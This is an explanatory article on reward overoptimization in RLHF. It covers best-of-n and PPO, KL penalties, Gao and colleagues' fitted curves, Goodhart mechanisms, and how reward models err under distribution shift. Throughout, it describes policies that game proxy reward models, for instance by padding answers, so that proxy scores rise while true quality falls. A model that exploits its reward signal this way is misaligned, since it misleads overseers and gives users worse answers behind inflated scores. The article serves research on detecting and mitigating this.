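# Reward overoptimization when the reward model is used outside its training distribution

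## Reward models, proxy and gold scores, and two ways to optimize

Reward overoptimization is a failure in training language models. Developers cannot judge every answer a model gives, so they train a second model to imitate human judgment and then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. The answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the scores keep rising. This is an instance of economist Charles Goodhart's law, which people now usually state as the rule that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

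The scoring model is the reward model, and the language model being improved is the policy. Both are parts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind InstructGPT (OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT) and many later assistants. Researchers have known about overoptimization since the early days of RLHF, and it persists. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as consistent across training methods and model sizes. The best-known measurements come from experiments in which the reward model was trained on responses from the same policy it later scored. But developers also download other people's reward models, or keep an old one while the policy and its users change. Much less is known about overoptimization under those conditions.

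### From comparisons to a score

A reward model's training data usually consist of comparisons, because people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The user prefers GPT-4's answer.

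To turn choices like this into scores, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The reward model itself is normally a language model whose last layer, which would predict the next word, makes way for a layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights to minimize the average of

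−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response))

over all the comparisons. A pair in the right order with a three-point lead adds about 0.05 to this loss, and the same pair in the wrong order adds about 3.05.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, because those are the responses people compare. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so scores have no natural zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the unoptimized policy averaged zero.

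The loss also contains no information about why a response was preferred. In the PRISM example, the correct answer is also the longer one, so a reward model that scored only word count would fit that pair as well as one that scored factual accuracy. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses appear too often among the preferred ones in preference datasets, and reward models have favored length regardless of content since the first RLHF work on language models.

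### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model does not change the policy's weights. For each prompt, the developer draws n responses from the base policy (the policy before any optimization), scores them with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the base policy. A larger n optimizes harder but requires generating n responses for every one returned.

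Researchers measure how far such a procedure has moved from the base policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimized policy π it is

KL = the average, over responses y that π produces, of log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that the base policy would rarely give.

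For best-of-n, the standard formula for the KL divergence from the base policy is log n − (n−1)/n. To derive it, suppose u is the fraction of the base policy's responses to a prompt that score below a given response. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection makes a response at rank u more likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses, log n + (n−1) × (−1/n), which equals the formula above. It gives 1.84 nats for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Larger divergences require many more responses, and Gao and colleagues drew up to 60,000 to reach about 10 nats.

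The formula is exact only if the same response never comes up twice, as the derivation assumes. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound for real language models. If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For an answer of several paragraphs, δ is tiny; at δ = one in a billion and n = 1,000, the overshoot is at most 0.002 nats. The formula can be far less accurate for short answers. If a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward model favors 1, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at around n = 20 for a prompt asking for the capital of France. Graphs that use it for one-word answers therefore show best-of-n further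 from the base policy than it really is.

### PPO with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Most of the relevant experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which runs in a loop:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete response, and the training code subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy. The reward becomes r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)), where β sets the strength of the penalty.
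3. A separate network, the value function, estimates the reward to expect, which makes it easier to tell a good response from a lucky prompt.
4. An update makes responses that beat the expectation more likely and the others less likely. PPO clips the update so that no single step moves the policy far from its predecessor.
5. The new policy writes the next batch.

Clipping limits how fast the policy changes, and the penalty limits how far it moves from the base policy overall. The penalty can be weak. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to test reward models, used PPO with β = 0.05. At that setting, a response must become e^20 (nearly 500 million) times more likely than under the base policy before it loses one point of reward. If PPO found the exact optimum, each response would have a probability proportional to π_base(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β), so a smaller β gives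 the reward model's scores more weight relative to the base policy.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts, gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason depends on labelers having compared summaries from the initial policy, among other sources, so that staying near that policy meant staying near the reward model's training data. The penalty measures only the distance from the initial policy. If the reward model was trained on some other model's responses, a policy can stay close to the initial one and still produce outputs unlike those the reward model saw in training.

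KL divergence is also a poor yardstick for comparing PPO with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL for a similar amount of improvement or harm. Part of the problem is that a policy can change in ways that don't affect the score but still add to the divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the reward model's score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. A finding that one method does better "at the same KL" therefore needs careful interpretation.

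### Gold scores and overoptimization

The proxy score is the one being optimized, and a rise in it is almost no evidence that responses have improved. Beirami and colleagues showed that, judged by the proxy score, best-of-n beats a single response from the base policy up to n/(n+1) of the time, and comes close to that limit when the base policy rarely repeats a response. For n = 16, the limit is 94%. This result doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, so a model that assigned scores at random would give the same win rate when judged by its own scores.

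An experiment therefore needs a gold score, a separate measure that stands for true quality. Stiennon and colleagues used human judgment, the obvious choice, but tracing a curve takes a great many labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels and used them as proxies. The gold model could then score as many responses as the experiment required. This setup measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but, as they acknowledged, not any gap between the gold model's labels and what people actually want. Malik and colleagues relied mostly on benchmarks with checkable answers, such as math problems and programming tasks. Scores on these benchmarks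 are hard to game, but they cover only part of what people want from an assistant.

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls. Stiennon and colleagues found an early example using human judges. They trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under heavier optimization the labelers' preference fell below the reward model's prediction, until the two were negatively correlated. Gao and colleagues later fitted equations to such curves for both optimization methods. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting, which comes from training data that are too narrow for the eventual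 test. He attributes overoptimization to relying too heavily on an outside signal.

Not every bad outcome fits the definition of overoptimization. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a training run for a legal-reasoning model in which the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, neither improving nor declining. What an experiment can show also depends on how much of the gold-score curve it records. A full curve shows the rise, the peak and the fall, while the peak alone shows the best result that the reward model can deliver. If only the end point is recorded, a low gold score could mean either that optimization went too far or that the reward model was never useful.

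### Selecting noise and leaving the familiar region

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy that is right on average can lead to worse results. Two of them matter most here.

Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. Suppose that among ordinary answers the longer ones tend to be better, because some are more thorough, though others are merely wordy. A reward model that favors length will pick out thoroughness and padding together. The chosen answer is better than average and not as good as its score suggests. Gao and colleagues put this in a formula. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

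expected gold score = average gold score + (proxy score − average proxy score) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

When noise and quality have equal variance, the gold score rises by an average of one point for every two points of proxy score. More noise makes this gain smaller but never negative. Since the gold score in their experiments did eventually fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that there was another cause, or that the noise did not meet the assumptions behind this result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the noise follows a power law with a heavier tail than quality does, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so noise alone can produce a fall.

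Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the earlier relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose the training comparisons contain answers of 50 to 300 words, and longer answers are better within that range. A reward model may extend the trend indefinitely. Optimization then finds 2,000-word answers that score highly but that people don't want to read. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as an example, and report seeing policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. They expected this mechanism to be the main cause of the falling gold scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply as optimization increases.

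Length remains a problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning with a method related to PPO doubled the average response length of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A version that reduced the reward for longer responses achieved comparable or better quality at 1,178 tokens. These results cover only the end points of training, and chat quality improved in both cases, so they show a policy exploiting length but not a fall in gold score.

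### Shift before optimization and shift because of it

Optimization can produce the unfamiliar responses that may cause extremal failures. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. This optimization-induced shift can occur even when the reward model was perfectly matched to the policy at the start. Under PPO, the responses drift from batch to batch. Best-of-n always draws candidates from the base policy, and a larger n only makes rarer ones more likely to appear.

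A starting shift is a mismatch that exists before any optimization. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives part of this shift its own term, which measures the difference between the labeled prompts and the prompts used later and stays fixed during training. Another term measures the difference in responses and depends on the policy's current parameters. It can also be nonzero before optimization, since the base policy may already write differently from the model that supplied the labeled responses.

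Starting shifts can take several forms. The prompts may be unfamiliar, as when a reward model trained on everyday chat scores responses to requests for legal advice. The prompts may be familiar but the responses may come from a different model, whose outputs differ in length, layout and typical errors. The whole task or language may also change. For example, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. A change of task normally alters both prompts and responses, which makes it hard to tell which change made the scores less accurate.

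A reward model is trained from a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model, which may also differ from the model the policy was trained from. This mismatch can occur without any difference in data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which reward models built on different base models ended up with different biases, even with the same comparisons and training settings. Malik and colleagues likewise distinguish a reward model built on a different model from one trained on different prompts. A downloaded reward model may well have both mismatches, in which case a poor result has at least two possible explanations.

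The question is whether a distribution shift that is present before optimization begins changes the curve of gold score against optimization, and whether it does so equally for best-of-n and PPO. The shift could add noise, so that each point of proxy score brings less quality from the start. It could also place the policy closer to the edge of the region where the reward model is reliable, so that the gold score peaks earlier and falls more steeply. Or the curve might hardly change, because the reward model's errors are on responses the policy never produces. Best-of-n and PPO explore different responses, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

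## The curves when the reward model is trained on the policy's own responses

Measuring the effect of a starting shift requires curves from a case without one. The standard curves come from Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 optimized GPT-3 policies against reward models trained on comparisons of the policy's own responses. Those models are old and small by current standards, but later studies have often reused the design or compared their own data with the 2022 equations.

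### The 2022 experiment

The setup copied InstructGPT's. The prompts covered a broad range of instructions, and the policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, had already been trained on human-written demonstrations. The policy wrote 100,000 pairs of responses, which the gold model labeled. The proxies trained on 90,000 of these comparisons, and the other 10,000 were used for validation. The training data contained the policy's style, its typical errors and the kind of prompt it would face later, so any mismatch that developed came from the optimization.

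The gold model has the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors. Exploiting a shared error raises both scores, so the gold score can't be used to detect it. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues warn that the synthetic setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

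The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 60,000. Results for smaller n were averaged over subsets of one large pool of responses, which gives a much steadier estimate than drawing a fresh set for each n. All but one series of PPO runs had no KL penalty.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy and n = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a remark about potholes, which had the highest proxy score of the three (0.95) and also the highest gold score (0.55). Gold scores on a single prompt can rise and fall like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

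### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. With the base policy's average gold score at zero, their fits are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is the quality gained per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks. Both constants differ between methods and may change with the reward model. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of PPO's KL penalty.

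The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd. It peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance α/2β as the maximum score. The PPO curve has slope α − β log d − β and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times that distance.

The gain falls back to zero when the expression in parentheses equals zero. For best-of-n this happens at d = α/β, twice the peak distance, and for PPO at d = e^(α/β), e times the peak distance. Since KL is the square of d, best-of-n returns to its starting quality at 4 times the KL of its peak, and PPO at e² (about 7.4) times the KL of its peak.

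Let x be the distance divided by the distance at which the curve peaks. The two curves are then x(2 − x) and x(1 − log x), each multiplied by its peak score, whatever α and β are.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Share of the peak gain at half the peak distance | 75% | 85% |
| Share of the peak gain at twice the peak distance | 0% | 61% |
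| KL at which the gain returns to zero | 4 × peak KL | about 7.4 × peak KL |

Relative to its own peak, PPO's gold score rises sooner and falls more slowly than best-of-n's. Few best-of-n experiments could show the full decline. If the gold score peaked at n = 64, the gain would vanish at a KL divergence of 12.7 nats, which would take about 890,000 responses per prompt to reach.

The evidence for the best-of-n equation is stronger than the evidence for the PPO equation. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n equation when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it at 10 nats, where it predicted the gold scores well. They chose the PPO equation after seeing all the data, and could test it only by fitting the early part of each run and extending the curve. The PPO equation also has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right. Replacing log d with log(1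 + d) fixes this but gave much worse extrapolations. Replacing it with a power of d required a third constant, and the best fits made the exponent so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one. Neither equation fit the proxy scores satisfactorily.

Larger reward models did better under both methods. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For PPO, the same α fit every size, so larger reward models did better only through a smaller β, which made the peak later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons was clearly better than training on 2,000, while making four passes over the same 2,000 didn't help.

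Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, though the larger policy gained less, having started from better responses.

They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization at n = 1,000, whatever their size and training data. If so, a developer could estimate robustness from the loss without running the optimization. But the held-out comparisons came from the same policy as the training data, so the rule may not apply to a reward model trained on another policy's responses.

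### Why PPO uses more KL

PPO uses more KL than best-of-n because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n searches close to the base policy, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 responses adds only about 4 nats.

Policy changes that affect neither score increase the KL but don't show up in a graph of gold score against proxy score, which helps explain why best-of-n and PPO look more alike there. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed the same similarity with human labelers, who rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally at a given average reward, although the PPO policy was farther from the base policy.

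The likeness is not complete, because in the experiment by Gao and colleagues PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but then peaked at a higher gold score. Best-of-n also gains more gold score per nat of KL divergence. So even with a matched reward model, which method withstands optimization better depends on the measure.

### What the KL penalty did

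Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty in only one series of runs, varying its strength with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL, but the gold score at any given KL was the same as without the penalty. Stopping the unpenalized run early would therefore have given the same result. They left the penalty out of their other runs because it raised the proxy score at a given KL without improving the gold score, which widened the gap between the two.

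The result is less certain than the curves themselves. Leo Gao, answering questions online as leogao, said that it is based on the gold curves overlapping, that some other hyperparameters had not produced it, and that the team was less confident in it than in the paper's other findings. One reader pointed out that the penalized and unpenalized policies cannot be the same, since their proxy scores differ. Gao guessed that a penalized run takes many more steps to reach the same KL and that something odd happens in those extra steps.

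Lambert's textbook says that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence but may require more training steps. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared several penalty strengths in PPO experiments and found that the gold score rose consistently only near the initial policy. The paper's explanation is that the penalty keeps the policy within some distance of where it started, but the region where the reward model is reliable has a different shape.

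### Reading α and β as two kinds of Goodhart

Gao and colleagues relate α and β to the two Goodhart mechanisms. In both methods the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. If the proxy were perfect, the gold score would rise at the same rate, so they interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible for the fall in gold scores and accounts for most of the β term, which outweighs the gain at large distances and eventually makes the loss unbounded. On this reading, reward models become smoothly more robust as they get larger, because β declines smoothly with size. This reading also leads to a formula for repeated retraining, which should offset losses from β but not those from α.

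The experiment did not test this interpretation. Gao and colleagues moved responses away from the training data only by optimizing harder, so distance from the data and optimization pressure always rose together. A reader of the online post doubted that Goodhart effects can be separated so neatly, and leogao conceded that the division is "a bit blurry" outside the simple noise case. The 2023 version omits the passage on extremal Goodhart but keeps the one on α.

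A starting shift could provide the missing test of this interpretation, because it moves the training data away from the policy before optimization begins. If the interpretation is right, the shift should mainly raise β, while noisier labels should mainly lower α. An experiment must record the peak's height as well as its position to tell these effects apart, because the position depends only on the ratio α/β. For best-of-n, halving α and doubling β both halve the peak distance, but halving α cuts the peak score to a quarter, while doubling β cuts it to a half.

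### Curves since 2022

The same rise and fall appeared under PPO in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which used a similar synthetic design with a gold model much larger than the proxy. On both of its datasets, the gold score eventually began to decline while the proxy score kept climbing. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a proof that true performance also follows a single rise and fall under methods that, like best-of-n, are applied at inference time and don't change the model's weights. This is a weaker claim than a parabola in d, since many curves have one peak.

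In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), IPO and SLiC train the policy directly on the comparisons, by making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, Reddit summaries and seven KL budgets. Instead of a gold score, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell with KL under all three methods, though the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Runs with wide KL budgets often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' PPO equation fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic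 in KL, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well. The fits therefore support a rise and fall with d, but give no particular reason to prefer the PPO equation's logarithm. The experiments are also not a strictly matched baseline, because the comparisons came from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset and not from Pythia's own responses.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) contains the newest full trajectories, which also begin with a distribution shift. Its reward models are judges, language models that read two stories and pick the better one. The judges learned from pairs of human-written Reddit stories that a 32-billion-parameter gold judge had labeled. They then compared stories by a Qwen3 policy, which trained on their verdicts with an online form of DPO, writing new pairs as it went. With a trained 4-billion-parameter judge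 that reasons before it answers, a policy of the same size peaked at a gold rating of 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by step 460. With an off-the-shelf judge of the same size and type, the policy peaked lower but was at 542 at that step, so comparing only the end points would favor the off-the-shelf judge. The gold judge had also learned only from human stories, so its ratings of the policy's late output are uncertain.

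### A ceiling from the preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the height of the peak. They start from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, and the gold score of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible, meaning a candidate answer, with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the scores or of the prompt to come, and a KL budget of K nats. The theorem is that no policy can then beat the base policy's average gold score by more than

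σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The bound has two parts, each with a short proof. The first uses the KL budget. The base policy chooses without regard to the gold scores, so a general inequality about KL divergence limits the gain of any policy within K nats of it to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. Minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). Since d = √K, this limit rises in proportion to d, much as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n scores did at first. At least for normally distributed scores, the limit also rules out the infinite initial slope of their PPO equation.

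M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are admissible for the new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so its expected score is the average. At best, the policy can find the highest-scoring of the admissible responses in the data, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that reach this ceiling up to a constant factor, with both exact and noisy labels. They conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information in the data and a larger one risks overoptimization. In the constructed cases, each response's proxy score equals its expected gold score given the data. The gold score of a policy that maximizes such a proxy therefore levels off as the budget grows and cannot fall on average.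 A decline requires a proxy with systematic errors, which the ceiling does not describe, so the theorem alone does not imply one.

The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. As in the 2022 experiments, the responses used for training and evaluation came from the same policy, in this case a fixed Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. The evaluation used 128 new prompts from the same collection of chat conversations, with 8,192 responses to each, which allows best-of-n up to a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

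For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues took the highest gold score at any n and checked how these maxima grew with M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a straight line in √(log M) gave an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. A line in log M fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and with noisy labels it fit very slightly better than √(log M). The two are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons because √(log M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 and is nearly a straight line in log M. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √(log M) fit better than log M.

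These fits use only the peak gold scores, so they don't reflect whether, or how far, the score fell afterwards. Aouad and colleagues plot complete best-of-n curves for four dataset sizes, but they don't mention any decline past the peak when describing the results. The study therefore supports a rule for the best result a proxy can deliver, but doesn't establish what happens when optimization continues.

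Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second method, tilting, which they describe as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It weights each of the same 8,192 responses in proportion to the exponential of its scaled proxy score. Tilting doesn't train a policy, and it can only reweight responses the base policy has already written. Its close agreement with best-of-n is therefore weak evidence about PPO, which can learn to produce responses that would never appear in such a pool. Aouad and colleagues list policy training among the next things to test.

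The larger datasets had more prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the growth in the peak may therefore come from the variety of prompts and not from the number of comparisons. This matters when the reward model is used on unfamiliar prompts.

In the theory, p represents how much the responses in the comparisons overlap with possible answers to the new prompt. The higher p is, the more of what the reward model learned carries over. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure, do not treat it as central, and did not vary it in their experiments, but it is the only term in their formula that accounts for unfamiliar prompts. With M = 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data ceiling is about 3.9σ, and a KL budget beyond 7.6 nats (n of about 5,400) cannot raise it. With p = 0.0001, the ceiling drops to about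 2.5σ, and the useful budget ends at 3.0 nats (n = 56). The ceiling depends only on the product of p and M, so restoring it to 3.9σ at the lower p would take 10 million comparisons.

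## How reward models err on unfamiliar prompts and responses

In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, a response that the comparisons don't cover has an average expected score. A trained reward model, however, gives every response a definite score, even unfamiliar ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model's generalization gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it does so on the optimized policy's responses. Most studies use a simpler measure, the reward model's accuracy on prompts or responses that the researchers altered without any optimization. Accuracy is how often the model gives the better response the higher score, and guessing gives 50%.

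### Translated summaries

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had built on DeBERTa, a 2021 language model. They used the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, which resemble the reward model's training data. To create a shift, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

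| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses cost 6.6 points of accuracy, nearly a third of the reward model's lead over guessing, while translating the prompts cost only 2. Even when LeVine and colleagues replaced the prompts with random words, accuracy fell less than they expected. The scores therefore probably depended heavily on the summary alone, for instance on how fluent it was. (The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) attributes the 65.7% to random word replacement, but the figure comes from the translation test.)

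### Overconfidence

The last column of the table concerns confidence, the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the higher-scoring response of being the better one. A reward model is calibrated if it is right about 95% of the time on pairs with 95% confidence, 80% of the time on pairs with 80% confidence, and so on. To measure departures from this, LeVine and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten bins by confidence and computed

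expected calibration error = the sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Suppose the reward model ranks half the pairs with 90% confidence but gets only 75% of them right, and ranks the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The calibration error is then 7.5%.

Translation gives only one size of shift, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with increasing probability. When they scrambled the responses mildly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they scrambled them heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original English. Better calibration doesn't make the scores useful, since a reward model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated. Translated responses behaved like mildly scrambled ones,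 with about 15% of words changed.

Mild unfamiliarity may therefore be more dangerous for optimization than greater unfamiliarity. Best-of-n and PPO both act on the reward model's scores, and an overconfident model still produces large score differences when its rankings have become less reliable. A policy that drifts gradually from the training data would also reach mildly unfamiliar responses first.

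These tests do not closely match the shifts that developers face. Translation keeps the content of a response and changes nearly every word, whereas a different policy may write fluent English with new kinds of errors. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that word scrambling may not represent any real shift, and that under heavy scrambling the original preference may no longer hold. They also tested only one reward model. Most importantly, they did not select the translated or scrambled responses for high scores, as optimization would.

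*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* measured a proxy reward model's accuracy in conditions closer to actual use, during three PPO runs. Each pair had one response from the current policy and one from the initial model, with the better one labeled by a gold model. Accuracy was 72% to 76% when the responses stayed within what the training data supported, about the same as on the ordinary test set. It was 58% to 62% when they did not, and unsupported responses became more common as training went on. The unsupported pairs may also have been closer in quality and so harder to rank, which could explain part of the gap.

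### A detector based on the scores

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone, which would work even for a reward model whose training data are secret. They adapted the energy score, a method from image classification. For two responses with scores r₀ and r₁, it is

S = −log(e^(r₀) + e^(r₁)).

A high value of S is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar pair. Scores of 2 and 1 give S = −2.3, while scores of −2 and −3 give S = 1.7.

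The detector was modestly effective. A randomly chosen pair with a translated response had a higher energy score than a randomly chosen English pair 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 63% when only the prompt was translated and 77% when both the prompt and the response were. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar examples, the detector accepted 71% of the pairs with translated responses.

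A more basic problem for overoptimization is that the energy score falls as the reward scores rise, so it can flag only pairs with low reward scores. Optimization produces responses with high reward scores, and the detector will classify any whose scores are far too high as especially familiar. The energy score also depends on the overall level of the reward scores for a prompt, which is arbitrary. A method that penalizes uncertain rewards needs a measure of uncertainty that can be high when the reward score is high.

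### Explicit, implicit and generative reward models

Newer studies compare different kinds of reward model under shift. An explicit reward model is the usual kind. DPO trains the policy without one, but the resulting policy defines an implicit reward,

r(x, y) = β·log(π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π_ref is the model before DPO training and β is a constant. A response scores highly if DPO made it much more likely. Generative reward models, in the classification by Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, give their verdict as text, and developers can use the probability of the verdict's wording as a score.

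Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons, using language models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Neither kind had an advantage on familiar test data. On datasets from other sources, the explicit reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. Lin and colleagues reported that the implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most. The explicit models were also more accurate when only the responses changed, which was tested by having Llama-3-8B models write new responses to familiar prompts. They were again more accurate when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, though the summaries changed too.

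Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the result depends on the kind of shift. They trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, either on 2,000 chat comparisons or on 1,000 math comparisons. These are the average accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
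| Chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Chat | The same, responses paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| Chat | The same, responses in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Chat | Math (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% | 49.7% |
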